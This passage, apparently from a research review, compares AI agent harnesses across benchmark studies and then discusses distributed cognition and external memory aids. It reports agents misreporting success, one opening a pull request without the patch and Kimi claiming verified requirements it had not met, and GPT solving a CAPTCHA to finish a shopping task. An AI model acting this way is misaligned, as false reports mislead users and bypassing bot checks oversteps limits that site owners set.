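Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code's success rate was 53.3 percent without the file and 55.6 percent with it, and Codex's was 58.8 percent without it and 56.9 percent with it. The study had at most 17 tasks per agent, and Khatri calculated that it would have missed even a 30-point effect nearly half the time. The larger study is therefore the main evidence that deleting the file does little harm.

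Both studies judged the code by whether it passed tests, so a file could get the agent to follow the team's naming rules, as its author intended, without changing the score. In one of Khatri's repositories, the file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished in about a quarter less time. This result covers only five tasks, but it suggests that a short note about something the model can't easily guess is worth keeping. Gloaguen and colleagues likewise recommend limiting these files to requirements that the repository doesn't already explain.

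### Safeguards that benchmarks do not score

A small harness may also look good because the benchmark supplies the safety controls it lacks. Barbaste and colleagues found that mini-SWE-agent's only safety controls are its limits on cost and steps. Codex has rules about which commands may run, a model that reviews approval requests, and a sandbox that restricts what a command can reach. These features don't raise a benchmark score if no command does any damage.

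Researchers usually prevent the damage themselves. Khatri, for example, cut off his agents' access to outside networks, removed credentials and blocked the command that publishes code before the agents started work. Anyone who gives a shell-only agent access to a company's servers has to provide equivalent protection, which makes the complete system larger.

Tau also lacked a check on the final result. In its one failure, the agent opened a pull request and reported the correct file count, but it had never created the required branch or applied the patch. The run ended without an error. The researchers noticed because they checked the repository, and an ordinary user would have had to do the same. A check before stopping could have caught the failure, but it would have added another component to the harness.

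### What deletion should do

Advocates of small harnesses can accept these exceptions. A sandbox protects the user, and a website's own functions give the agent access it would otherwise lack, so neither depends on a guess about the model's weaknesses. Other components do depend on such guesses, including planning steps, specialised search tools, and summaries of material the model could read for itself. Advocates predict that removing one of these, with the model and tasks unchanged, will lower success little or not at all. They also expect any loss to shrink with each new model, as more of the guesses become false.

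Some results already count against the first half of that prediction. When Hong and colleagues added code-search tools to mini-SWE-agent, its score with GPT-5.4-mini rose by eight points, so removing those tools would presumably lower it by about as much. Testing the second half means measuring the same components across several generations of models. If a search tool still added eight points after two or three generations, it would be hard to describe as a patch for a temporary weakness.

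## The case that the effect depends on the model, the harness and the task together

Some researchers think a harness is good or bad only for a particular model on a particular kind of task. They reject the assumption, shared by those who favor adding components and those who favor removing them, that a component's value stays much the same from one agent to the next. In their view, Amazon could gain by adding tools and GitHub by hiding them without either result supporting a general rule.

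### A score in four parts

Wang and colleagues, in their study of medical agents, write an agent's score as a sum:

score = μ + α + β + γ + ε

Here μ is the average over every model and harness in the study. The model effect α is how far this model's average lies above or below μ, and the harness effect β is the same for the harness. The interaction γ is the part of this pair's average that μ, α and β don't explain, and ε is the variation between repeated runs.

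When γ is small, a harness changes every model's score by about β, so whether the harness helps depends little on the model. When γ is larger than β, the same harness can raise one model's score and lower another's. The net harness effect then differs between models, and the average may not be close to the effect on any of them.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found that changing the harness reversed the ranking of two models. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 (57.14%) in OpenHands, an open-source harness that works with many vendors' models, and 19 (30.16%) in the minimal harness pi. GPT-6 Astra solved 31 (49.21%) in OpenHands and 38 (60.32%) in pi. Claude led by five tasks in OpenHands and trailed by 19 in pi, a swing of 24 tasks, or 38.1 percentage points.

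The four results average 31 tasks. Claude's average is 3.5 below that and OpenHands' is 2.5 above it, so if the effects of model and harness simply added together, Claude would have solved 30 tasks in OpenHands, but it solved 36. Claude solved 17 more tasks in OpenHands than in pi, while GPT solved seven fewer, so OpenHands' average advantage of five tasks would mislead a user of either model.

### Sixty-six combinations

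The example comes from a much larger experiment. Li and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses: OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, pi, and an agent they built with the openJiuwen framework. They also ran Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. They tested each of these 22 model-harness pairs on three sets of tasks: 120 general command-line tasks from TUA-Bench, 99 professional workflows from ALE-CLI, and the 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. That makes 66 combinations and 6,204 scored runs. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 4.

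| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | pi | openJiuwen | Claude Code or Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 | 49.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 | 55.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 41.3 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 7.9 | – |

Claude beats GPT in OpenHands but loses to it in the other three harnesses that ran both. The number of tools can't explain the 38-point swing, since OpenHands has five tools and pi has four. The swing is in the same direction on the other two benchmarks but much smaller, at 11 points on TUA-Bench and 8 on ALE-CLI.

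The best harness also changed with the task. GPT did best in openJiuwen on TUA-Bench and in pi on the other two benchmarks, and the best harness changed at least once for Claude, GLM and DeepSeek too. Kimi was the exception, scoring highest in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 6 to 11 points. It scored higher in openJiuwen than in each benchmark's next-best harness on 55 of the 282 tasks and lower on 27, so a few lucky tasks don't account for the lead.

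Models did not consistently score highest in their own company's harness. Claude did best in Claude Code on two benchmarks, but on Terminal-Bench it scored 7.9 points lower there than in OpenHands. GPT did not score highest in Codex on any of the three benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro, run in DeepSeek's harness, got its highest score on Terminal-Bench but its lowest on the other two benchmarks. *From Evidence to Action* also found no clear difference between running Claude or GPT in a harness from its own family and running it in Inspect.

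Spending more did not reliably improve results either. On Terminal-Bench, GPT cost $4.66 per task in pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it scored eight points lower. Claude cost $20.28 per task in pi and about $12.93 in OpenHands, where it solved nearly twice as many tasks.

### Whether a failure comes back to the model

To find out why pairs differed, Li and colleagues read the records of matched runs and coded 192 failure signals, such as error messages and failed tests, along with what the agent did next. In 180 cases the model responded without prompting from the harness. It usually diagnosed or patched the problem, which worked in 116 of 133 cases. Models could generally repair a failure they knew about, so the outcome depended a lot on whether the harness returned the failure in a form they could use.

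OpenHands stops a run when the agent repeats the same failing action several times. This rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi was sending edit calls that lacked the required content. In one task, repairing a payments system, Kimi finished its design but then sent the same malformed edit four times, so OpenHands stopped the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in both pi and openJiuwen. Kimi avoided the error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

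The shell in pi has no default time limit. In 34 runs the last command never finished, so the model received nothing further and the run sat idle until its deadline. Kimi failed an image-editing task this way. It had started the image editor GIMP with a script that never told it to quit, and the run ended after 40 minutes with no output file. In openJiuwen, Kimi made the same mistake, but the harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi worked out that the script lacked a quit command and found that, by luck, GIMP had already written the image. It then checked the image and finished in 11 minutes.

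GPT needed this protection much less, because it set its own time limits on 56 to 67 percent of its shell calls in pi. When a reply hits the cap on output length, pi ends the run, whereas openJiuwen prompts the model to continue. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero.

Persistence can also raise a score in a way the user would not want. In a shopping task, GPT encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out, and asked the user to complete it. The runs in pi and DeepSeek Harness ended there and scored zero. openJiuwen twice sent a standard message telling GPT to continue working, and GPT then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the test and completed the task.

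Better feedback from the harness would not have prevented most of Kimi's remaining failures in openJiuwen. Of its 45 failed Terminal-Bench tasks there, 35 ended with Kimi reporting that it had verified every requirement. In one, Kimi had to design a games console whose video output matched a reference exactly. It compared one frame of its output with a different frame of its own model, found no mismatch and reported success, although 123 of 61,440 pixels were wrong. The faulty test was Kimi's own, so the harness had no error to return.

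A failure visible in the run records may not explain the scores. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at office tasks on which Kimi K2.7 averaged 70 out of 100 in OpenCode but only 12 in pi. In 40 percent of the pi runs, Kimi at some point planned an action in its reasoning but produced neither a tool call nor a message. Those runs scored less than 1.3 points below the other pi runs, so something else lowered nearly all the pi scores.

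### Grids with repeated runs

Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence of interaction than Li and colleagues do, because they ran every task four times. They tested four models in four harnesses on four benchmarks, and three of those models on two more benchmarks. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost in Codex compared with OpenCode, on 45 of the longer SWE-bench tasks and on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over very long contexts.

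| Model | SWE-bench | LOCA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | +3.9 | +19.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | −32.2 | +66.0 |
| Kimi K2.7 | −38.3 | +26.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +4.4 | +15.3 |

On SWE-bench, MiniMax solved 63 percent of the tasks in OpenCode and 31 percent in Codex. On LOCA-Bench, it solved 21 percent in OpenCode and 87 percent in Codex. The better harness for MiniMax therefore depends on the task. But all four models scored highest in Codex on LOCA-Bench, so a harness can be good for a kind of task regardless of the model.

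*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a preregistered study, tested five models in three harnesses, with three attempts per question. The first harness was a plain loop, the second split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third made the model write a plan before it could use any tools. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 percent in the plain loop and 84 percent in the three-role harness. These figures exclude runs that failed because of an error in Anthropic's web service. Counting those runs as wrong answers narrows the gap from 28 points to 14.

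The three roles helped all three Claude models, by 19 to 28 points with the broken runs left out. The gains for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were 6 and 2 points, and neither was distinguishable from zero. A test firmly rejected the hypothesis that all five models responded alike to the harnesses.

However, the plain loop had a web browser where the other two harnesses had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor. Some of the apparent benefit of structure for Claude may therefore come from the different tools. The two structured harnesses had identical tools, so tools can't explain why the choice between them affected one model more than another. On the easier questions, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6 percent when it had to plan first, clearly worse than with the three roles. GPT-5.5 scored about the same with either, at 84.9 percent with the plan and 84.3 percent with the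 roles.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, cover more kinds of work, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. On a set of live websites, Claude models did better in the BrowserUse harness, and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Harnesses built for one benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one. They did so in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified and in 9 of 12 on reproducing research papers. Kapoor and colleagues also found that runs in which the agent repaired a failed tool call or a missed instruction were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. This fits the account of failure feedback, though recovery may simply be easier on easier tasks.

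Their most surprising result was that raising reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model writes to itself before it acts, gave the same or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. We would expect roughly that split if the setting made no difference, so the result shows that extra reasoning did not reliably help those models, but it is weak evidence that extra reasoning harmed them.

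Newer models gain more consistently from higher effort. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that high effort raised the scores of five of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. On 28 tasks that required the agent to notice a problem nobody had assigned to it, Kimi's pass rate fell from 52 to 27 percent. At high effort, Kimi wrote more but made fewer tool calls, 54 per run instead of 89, and read less of the shared workspace where the problem was. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that higher effort helps on average but fails some tasks that lower effort solved, though this may just be variation between runs.

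### Dividing the credit

Researchers disagree widely about how much the harness contributes to an agent's score. *How good is your harness?* (ICML 2026) introduces a statistical method for estimating how much of the variation in agents' scores comes from their models and how much from their harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, choosing the best harness improved scores about as much as choosing the best model, and some harnesses worked better with some models than with others. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fitted a similar statistical model to results from eight language models and four harnesses across many benchmarks. The spread between the best and worst language model was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. However, the analysis estimates a single effect for each harness across all language models, so if a harness helped one and hurt another, those effects would partly cancel.

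Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers chose to compare, as two further grids show. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* tested three models with similar coding scores in three harnesses, ranging from a bare loop to one with retries, checks and recovery. It used 100 SWE-bench tasks, with two runs each. Wang and colleagues ran five models in five finished products on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The table uses the sum given earlier to divide the variation in each study's scores. The shares for Li and colleagues cover Terminal-Bench 4 and the four harnesses that ran all five models.

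| Study | Model | Harness | Interaction | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 88% | 2% | 10% | included in interaction |
| Wang and colleagues | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | 3% | 88% | 9% | included in interaction |

Models of very different strength produce a large model share, and harnesses chosen to differ in quality produce a large harness share, so neither 88 percent figure is a general fact about agents. The interaction accounts for about a tenth of the variation in all three grids, but its importance here depends on its size relative to the harness effect. In Li and colleagues' grid it is almost six times as large, so knowing which harness is best on average is little help to a user. In the SWE-bench grid it is about a ninth as large. More structure helped all three models there, which improved with each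 step up in harness and gained 8.5 to 13 points in total.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* concludes that a benchmark score should not count as a comparison of models unless the harness is public. It proposes a "Harness Card" listing the tools, context rules, retry and stopping rules, checks, permissions and budgets behind each score. Evaluators would either run every model in one named harness or vary both the model and the harness, using at least two of each.

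Running every model in one harness is cheaper, but the choice of harness can determine which model ranks first. A Terminal-Bench 4 leaderboard based on OpenHands would rank Claude above GPT, while one based on pi would put GPT 30 points ahead. Disclosing the harness lets readers see that the ranking may depend on it, but doesn't solve the problem.

### Faults that look like fit

Li and colleagues counted one run per task and did not measure how much their scores vary between runs. If each run were an independent draw, chance alone would produce roughly half of the interaction in their Terminal-Bench scores. The standard error of the 38-point swing would be about 12 points, so the swing is unlikely to be pure noise. But it is the largest of 60 such swings in that table, so it probably overstates the true difference. Wang and colleagues used three runs per task, and still found that the best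 harness was clearly ahead of the runner-up in only 2 of 20 combinations of model and task type.

A deeper objection is that some of these interactions are ordinary defects. A default time limit in pi would have helped Kimi and hardly hurt GPT, which mostly sets its own. Adding one would therefore improve the harness for everyone, as people who favor better engineering would predict. Twenty-five of Kimi's 62 Terminal-Bench runs in pi also ended because the connection to the model's provider failed, which is little evidence of how well Kimi and pi suit each other. And on two of the benchmarks, openJiuwen told the agent before each call how much time remained, which may account for part of its lead.

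*Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports a similar case on Terminal-Bench 2.1. With the same OpenAI model, switching from Codex to a harness called Terminus-2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points, but a larger budget for each task closed the gap. The model could do the work in either harness but ran out of time in Terminus-2. In the medical study, too, harnesses often differed in whether the agent answered at all. The share of questions answered varied by as much as 54 points between harnesses, while scores on the questions that every harness answered usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

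For a user with a deadline, an unfinished task is still a failure. But if engineers can remove a difference by changing one default, without harming any other model, that difference is poor evidence that models need different harnesses. Showing that they do requires a feature that helps one model and hurts another. Such a feature may explain why Claude's and GPT's results moved in opposite directions, but nobody has identified it. The 34 blocked runs in pi came from five models and two benchmarks, so they could account for Claude's loss of 17 tasks only if at least half of them were Claude's.

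### What would refute this view

Zhang and colleagues found that the harness that worked best with two models was also best or close to best for a third. If fit matters as much as its advocates think, a harness chosen this way should often be a poor choice. For each of three models, they picked the harness that did best with the other two, scoring harnesses by the share of a model's best result that they achieved. They ended up with OpenCode every time. It was the best harness for MiniMax and Kimi, and for Qwen it was only 2.7 points out of 100 behind Codex. OpenCode also ranked first overall when they left out any one model or benchmark.

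This is a small test, but it counts against the claim that no harness is good in itself. A larger test would first fix the obvious faults, so that every harness puts a time limit on commands and returns errors. Researchers would then run each pairing of model and harness several times. They would use half the tasks to choose a single harness for all models and a separate one for each model, then compare those choices on the other half. The view predicts that the separate harnesses will score higher by more than the variation between runs. If the single harness did as well on new tasks and new models, the interaction would be too small to guide the choice of harness. The same design can test individual components. Adding a time limit to pi should raise Kimi's score and leave GPT's about the same, and some other change should move Claude's and GPT's scores in opposite directions.

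## The view from distributed cognition: people and their tools as one system

Judging a language model and its tools as a single system resembles distributed cognition, an older approach to studying human work. Researchers in this field study thinking as something people do together with instruments, documents and one another, and try to explain the memory and accuracy of the whole system. Much of the theory comes from Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist who studied navigation aboard US Navy ships in the 1980s and later observed more than 100 airline flights from the cockpit.

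### Finding a ship's position

*Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) treats a ship's navigation team as one system that computes the ship's position. One person can usually do this work on the open sea, but near a port the calculations can be too much for one person, so a team takes over. Some members look at landmarks through a telescopic sight and read off each landmark's bearing, a three-digit number that gives its direction. Another member, the plotter, draws the bearings as lines on a chart, and the ship is where the lines cross.

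Two lines are enough for a position, but the procedure requires three. When the bearings are good, the three lines form a small triangle. Suppose an observer reports 182 instead of 128. The number looks plausible by itself, but the triangle comes out much larger, so the plotter knows that at least one bearing is bad.

The teams relied heavily on such checks. In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins found that team members made surprisingly many errors but corrected virtually all of them before the errors left the team. Anyone who saw only the finished positions would have greatly overestimated the individual sailors' accuracy.

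According to Seifert and Hutchins, a person can catch an error only if they can see it, know enough to recognise it, are paying attention, and are thinking about the work in a way that makes the error stand out. Plotters are well placed to catch errors because they have usually taken bearings themselves earlier in their careers. Observers often miss their own mistakes because they treat a bearing as a string of digits. If they pictured the direction, they would find some of their readings implausible. The instrument they used showed only part of the 360-degree circle, so Seifert and Hutchins suggest giving them a display of the whole circle.

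Adding people to a team does not necessarily make it more accurate. Some ships have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watches the others and does none of the calculations. An evaluator who helped with the calculations might prevent some errors but would have less attention left to catch the rest. Hutchins also ran computer simulations of groups and found that more communication did not always improve their results.

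### Remembering an airliner's speeds

Wings designed for fast flight cannot hold an airliner up at landing speed, so pilots extend panels called slats and flaps as the plane slows. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight and so changes from flight to flight. Extending the panels too early puts a heavy load on them, but waiting too long brings the plane closer to a stall.

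In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins describes how the crew of an MD-80 handles these numbers. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when the crew is not very busy, one pilot reads the plane's weight from a display and opens a booklet of cards to the page for that weight. For 122,000 pounds, the card gives minimum speeds of 227 knots with the panels retracted and 177 with only the slats extended, and a landing speed of 128 with full flaps. Each pilot then slides four small pointers, called speed bugs, to the relevant speeds on the rim of the airspeed dial.

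After that, the pilots no longer have to recall or even read the numbers. When the needle gets close to a bug, the pilot flying the plane asks for the next setting and the other pilot moves the lever. On the final approach, an additional orange pointer marks the target speed, and the other pilot must announce any deviation of more than five knots. The base of that pointer is about ten knots wide, so the pilot only has to see whether the needle is touching it. The engineers chose that width to make the pointer easy to find without covering more than one large mark on the dial, and never planned for pilots to use it this way.

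Speed bugs let pilots judge whether two marks line up instead of recalling speeds and doing arithmetic. Hutchins argues that they don't help the pilots' own memories, although people usually call them a memory aid. The memory for the speeds belongs to the whole system of cards, pointers, spoken numbers and pilots. This system also contains several copies of each speed, and before landing the pilots compare their dials with each other and with the card.

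This account explains how a cockpit could be more reliable than a pilot's memory. But it is a somewhat stylised description based on manuals and observation, and it does not compare landings with and without the speed bugs. Experiments on simpler tasks give better evidence of how large such effects are.

### The system view and the personal view

Norman (1992), in *Design principles for cognitive artifacts*, uses the term "cognitive artifact" for a device that stores, displays or operates on information. A year earlier, he distinguished two ways of judging such a device. In the system view, an airline crew with a checklist forgets fewer steps than the same crew without one, so the checklist improves performance. In the personal view, the checklist gives the crew different work to do. Somebody has to write it, and the pilots have to remember to consult it and to read and interpret each item.

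Both views can be correct at once. Hutchins makes a similar point in *Cognitive Artifacts* about writing down something to remember. The note makes the information easier to recover, but the person recovers it by writing and reading, and their memory is no better than before.

The personal view helps explain why an apparently useful aid can fail. Norman's *The Power of Representation* describes a study that asked arthritis patients to write down their daily medication with the bottles in front of them. They made errors about 14 percent of the time on average, and patients with seven or more doses a day made them slightly over 30 percent of the time. Pharmacies sell boxes meant to make this easier, with a compartment for each day or time of day. When the researchers tested such boxes, one patient loaded twice the recommended dose into one box. Patients tended to load another box correctly,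 but took more than nine minutes on average.

A loaded pillbox makes it easy to see which pills to take at noon. But the hard part was working out what the prescriptions mean, and someone still has to do that to load the box.

After a mild stroke, a patient received a list of six drugs with instructions such as "1 tablet 3 times a day". To find out what to take at lunch, he had to read and interpret all six lines. The psychologist Ruth Day rearranged the same information as a table, with the drugs in rows and the times of day in columns, so the patient could just read down the lunch column. People in Day's experiments interpreted the table more accurately than the list.

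### Building rules into objects

Zhang (1991), in *The Interaction of Internal and External Representations in a Problem Solving Task*, measured what happens when a physical object takes over part of a mental task. Players solved a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle by moving three objects of different sizes between three places. They could move only one object at a time, could take only the largest object from any place, and could put it only where it would be the largest.

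In one version the objects were oranges on plates, and players had to remember all three rules. Another version used rings on poles, and players no longer had to remember the third rule because a ring cannot be removed from under another ring. The last version used full cups of coffee. Players didn't have to remember the second rule either, because putting a smaller cup on top of a larger one would spill the coffee.

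Eighteen students played all three versions in random order, after reciting the relevant rules twice without a mistake. The puzzle takes at least seven moves.

| Version | Rules to remember | Average time (seconds) | Average moves | Average errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oranges on plates | 3 | 131.0 | 19.7 | 1.4 |
| Rings on poles | 2 | 83.0 | 14.0 | 0.61 |
| Cups of coffee | 1 | 53.9 | 11.4 | 0.22 |

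Players made about six times as many errors with the oranges as with the coffee, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The number of errors with the rings and with the coffee did not differ statistically significantly. Every error broke a rule that the player had to remember, although all the players had just recited those rules correctly.

Dividing the errors by the number of moves and the number of remembered rules gives about 0.02 in each version, or roughly a 2 percent chance per move of breaking any given remembered rule. This calculation is rough, since some rules are easier to break than others. But it suggests that players made fewer errors because they had fewer rules to remember and finished in fewer moves, not because they became more careful with the remaining rules.

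Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, give two possible reasons for the shorter games. Players could see whether a move was allowed, which left them more attention for planning. The cups also made a good strategy easier to notice. In 16 of the 18 coffee games, players got the smallest cup to its destination first, after which the rest of the puzzle is easy. They did the same with the smallest object in only 11 of the orange games and 10 of the ring games.

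In two further experiments with 24 students each, the number of rules varied from one to four. One group had to remember all the rules. For the other group, the objects enforced every rule except the first. The table shows the average time in seconds, divided by the fewest moves needed to solve the puzzle.

| Number of rules | Players remember all the rules | Objects enforce all but one |
|---|---|---|
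| 1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 18.5 | 12.5 |

The second group made no errors, but its players still slowed down as the number of rules rose. Even when the objects make a rule impossible to break, the rule still limits the available moves, so the player may have to find a longer or less obvious route.

Whether an object enforces a rule can also depend on what the user knows or cares about. Players could physically spill the coffee, but the instructions told a story about a waitress serving customers, and the players understood that a waitress should not spill their drinks.

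### The cost of working outside the head

Kirsh argues in *Distributed cognition* that people depend on their surroundings to coordinate their mental resources with external tools. He suggests judging designs partly with measures from economics and computational complexity, because using a tool has drawbacks as well as benefits.

In a right-angled triangle, a line from the right angle to the middle of the longest side is half as long as that side. Most people who read that sentence would want to draw the triangle. They could work out everything in the drawing from the sentence alone, but the drawing stays the same while they think about something else, and they can measure it or show it to another person. Drawing also lets them work out the sentence's meaning one line at a time.

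People have to make a drawing before it can help them. They may also have to work to connect what is on the page with what is in front of them. A person using a map often has to turn it to match the streets, and someone following origami instructions may point back and forth between the diagram and the paper. If a page is cluttered, finding a fact on it may take longer than remembering the fact. The total effort an external aid requires therefore includes making it, finding the right part, relating that part to the task and interpreting it.

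Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, studied a case in which acting is faster than thinking. In the video game Tetris, players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Experienced players often rotated a shape more than they needed to, apparently because seeing it in different positions helped them decide where it would fit. Choosing the button took about two tenths of a second and the quarter turn on the screen took about one tenth, while imagining the same turn took about a second.

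Kirsh and Maglio call these actions "epistemic" because their purpose is to find something out. They would look like mistakes if we counted only the moves that bring a shape closer to its final position. They are worth making only while they are this quick. If the control took two seconds to respond, a player would do better to imagine the rotation.

### Relying on a notebook

Some aids become so familiar that people use them almost without thinking. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and goes there, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was at that address even before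 he looked it up.

Clark and Chalmers's argument depends on how Otto uses the notebook. He always has it, and when its information is relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it. He can easily get at the information and automatically trusts it. He also consciously accepted the information earlier, which is why it is in the notebook. They were less sure that this last condition was necessary.

Other philosophers object that using something constantly does not make it part of one's mind. Whichever side is right, the conditions don't guarantee that Otto can depend on the notebook. Because he trusts it automatically, he can use it quickly, but he would also go to the wrong place if someone changed the address.

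### Forgetting what is stored elsewhere

Cognitive offloading is the use of a physical action or an external store to reduce mental work. In *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), Sparrow, Liu and Wegner had people type trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would save the statements later recalled fewer of them than those who believed it would erase them. Poorer recall is harmless while the file is available, but leaves a person worse off if the file disappears.

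Offloading can also free up memory for other material. In *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (Storm and Stone, 2015), people studied one list of words and then another. They remembered more of the second list if they had saved the first before moving on. The benefit disappeared when saving was unreliable, presumably because people kept trying to remember the first list.

*Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) studies Otto's problem with an altered notebook more directly. People stored lists of words in an external file that they could consult during recall. The researchers secretly added a word to one of the lists. Participants rarely noticed, and often reported the added word as one they had studied. People relying on memory alone would have forgotten more of the real words, but they would not have been vulnerable to someone editing the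 file.

People sometimes misjudge when to use an aid. In *Optimal Use of Reminders* (2020), Gilbert and colleagues offered people a choice between remembering on their own for full points and using reminders for fewer points per item. Participants chose reminders too often to maximize their points, and they tended to underestimate their own memories.

### Copying errors and stale records

External stores can also preserve mistakes. Hutchins notes that swapping digits is probably the most common error when pilots read speeds from the card. A pilot who reads several speeds before setting any of them has to remember the numbers, and an interruption can easily disrupt that memory. If the pilot then moves a speed bug to the wrong place, it stays there, because the bug holds its position whether or not the setting is correct. That persistence is also what makes it better than memory.

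Comparing the two dials with the card should catch a bug in the wrong place. But if the pilot opened the booklet to the wrong weight, both dials match the card and all the speeds are wrong. The crew can discover this only by comparing the weight on the card with the weight display, which in the MD-80 is just above the place where the card normally goes. Additional copies protect against copying errors but not against a mistake in the original, which has to be checked against something independent of it.

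A record can also become wrong because the world changes, as happened aboard the cruise ship Royal Majesty in 1995. Soon after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its satellite positioning antenna came loose. The receiver switched to estimating the ship's position from its heading and speed, without correcting for wind or current. The autopilot kept steering by those estimates. About 34 hours later, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, some 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

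The officers regularly plotted the ship's position on a chart, but they took each position from the same receiver, so the chart agreed with the faulty estimates. The ship had a separate radio navigation system that could have revealed the error. Unlike the plotter with three bearings, the officers had no routine step in which a bad position would look wrong.

*On Your Watch*, an analysis of the accident, argues that automation changes the work it is meant to support and creates new ways to make errors. It can also delay the first chance to notice them. Replacing manual navigation had removed many opportunities for arithmetic mistakes, but also some of the work through which an officer might have noticed that the ship was drifting.

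Even an accurate record can mislead people through its format. Norman describes a map that uses darker shading for states where more homes have high levels of radon, a radioactive gas. States with no data are white, so they look the safest. The shading makes this mistake very easy, though readers can avoid it by checking the legend.

Such errors can come from a tool's design even when its user gets the blame. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes investigations in 1947 that attributed military aviation accidents to pilot error. When the psychologists Fitts and Jones studied the pilots' performance, they found systematic problems in how pilots read the instruments and used the controls. Telling pilots to be more careful would not have fixed those problems.

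### Competitive and complementary tools

David Krakauer, who studies the evolution of intelligence, distinguishes tools by how they affect people's own abilities. A complementary tool makes its user better at the task even without the tool. People who practise on an abacus can learn to calculate by picturing one. A competitive tool replaces an ability without developing it. Using a calculator does not teach multiplication, and a person who relies on one may get worse at it. Hutchins likewise expects people to develop the skills they use with an artifact, while the skills it displaces may decline.

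Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) looked for such an effect in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*. Among 50 regular drivers, those who had used GPS more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. The researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline. The follow-up group was very small, and the study did not assign drivers to use GPS, so something else could explain part of the relationship.

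A competitive tool can still be useful. A calculator makes arithmetic much more accurate, and few people need to multiply large numbers without one. The loss of skill matters when the tool fails, or when the user needs that skill to notice a wrong answer. A person who can estimate that 306 times 238 is about 70,000 is more likely to question a calculator that shows 7,282.8 after a misplaced decimal point.

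### Six conditions for a useful aid

Together, these studies suggest six conditions under which an external aid should improve performance, though none of the researchers proposed this exact list. The conditions can conflict. For example, an extra check makes errors easier to catch but makes the aid slower to use. Each condition comes with a test that could show it to be wrong.

1. **The aid removes a hard step.** It should replace something that people do slowly or badly with something they do easily, as the speed bugs do. A researcher can measure errors at each step with and without the aid. If the errors at the hard step remain, as they did with the pill boxes, the aid should bring little benefit.

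2. **Using it costs less than it saves.** The cost includes setting it up, finding the relevant part and connecting that part with the task. Making the aid slower or more cluttered, without changing its contents, should reduce the benefit and eventually turn it into a loss.

3. **Copying leaves its contents unchanged.** A test would have people transfer the same information several times and then compare the last copy with the first. If errors build up, a method with fewer transfers should do better.

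4. **It stays in step with the world.** The researcher changes the situation after the user has made the record, with or without updating the record. If people act on outdated information, they may do worse than people who have no record and have to look at the world again.

5. **Someone can see its errors.** That person also needs the knowledge and attention to recognise them. Researchers can plant errors in the aid and count how many people catch. A comparison with an independent source should reveal errors that a comparison with another copy misses.

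6. **People use it when it helps.** An experiment can compare people who choose when to use the aid with people who must always use it or must do without it. If people choose well, they should do at least as well as either of the other groups, after counting the cost of making the choice.

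## Does a tool lower accuracy before it does any work?

A tool can affect a language model that never calls it, because the tool's schema is in the context either way. Two experiments from 2026 were designed to measure that effect, and accuracy fell sharply in both. The drops had different causes, though, and much of the apparent effect of having a tool may come from the prompt around it.

### Questions that needed no tool

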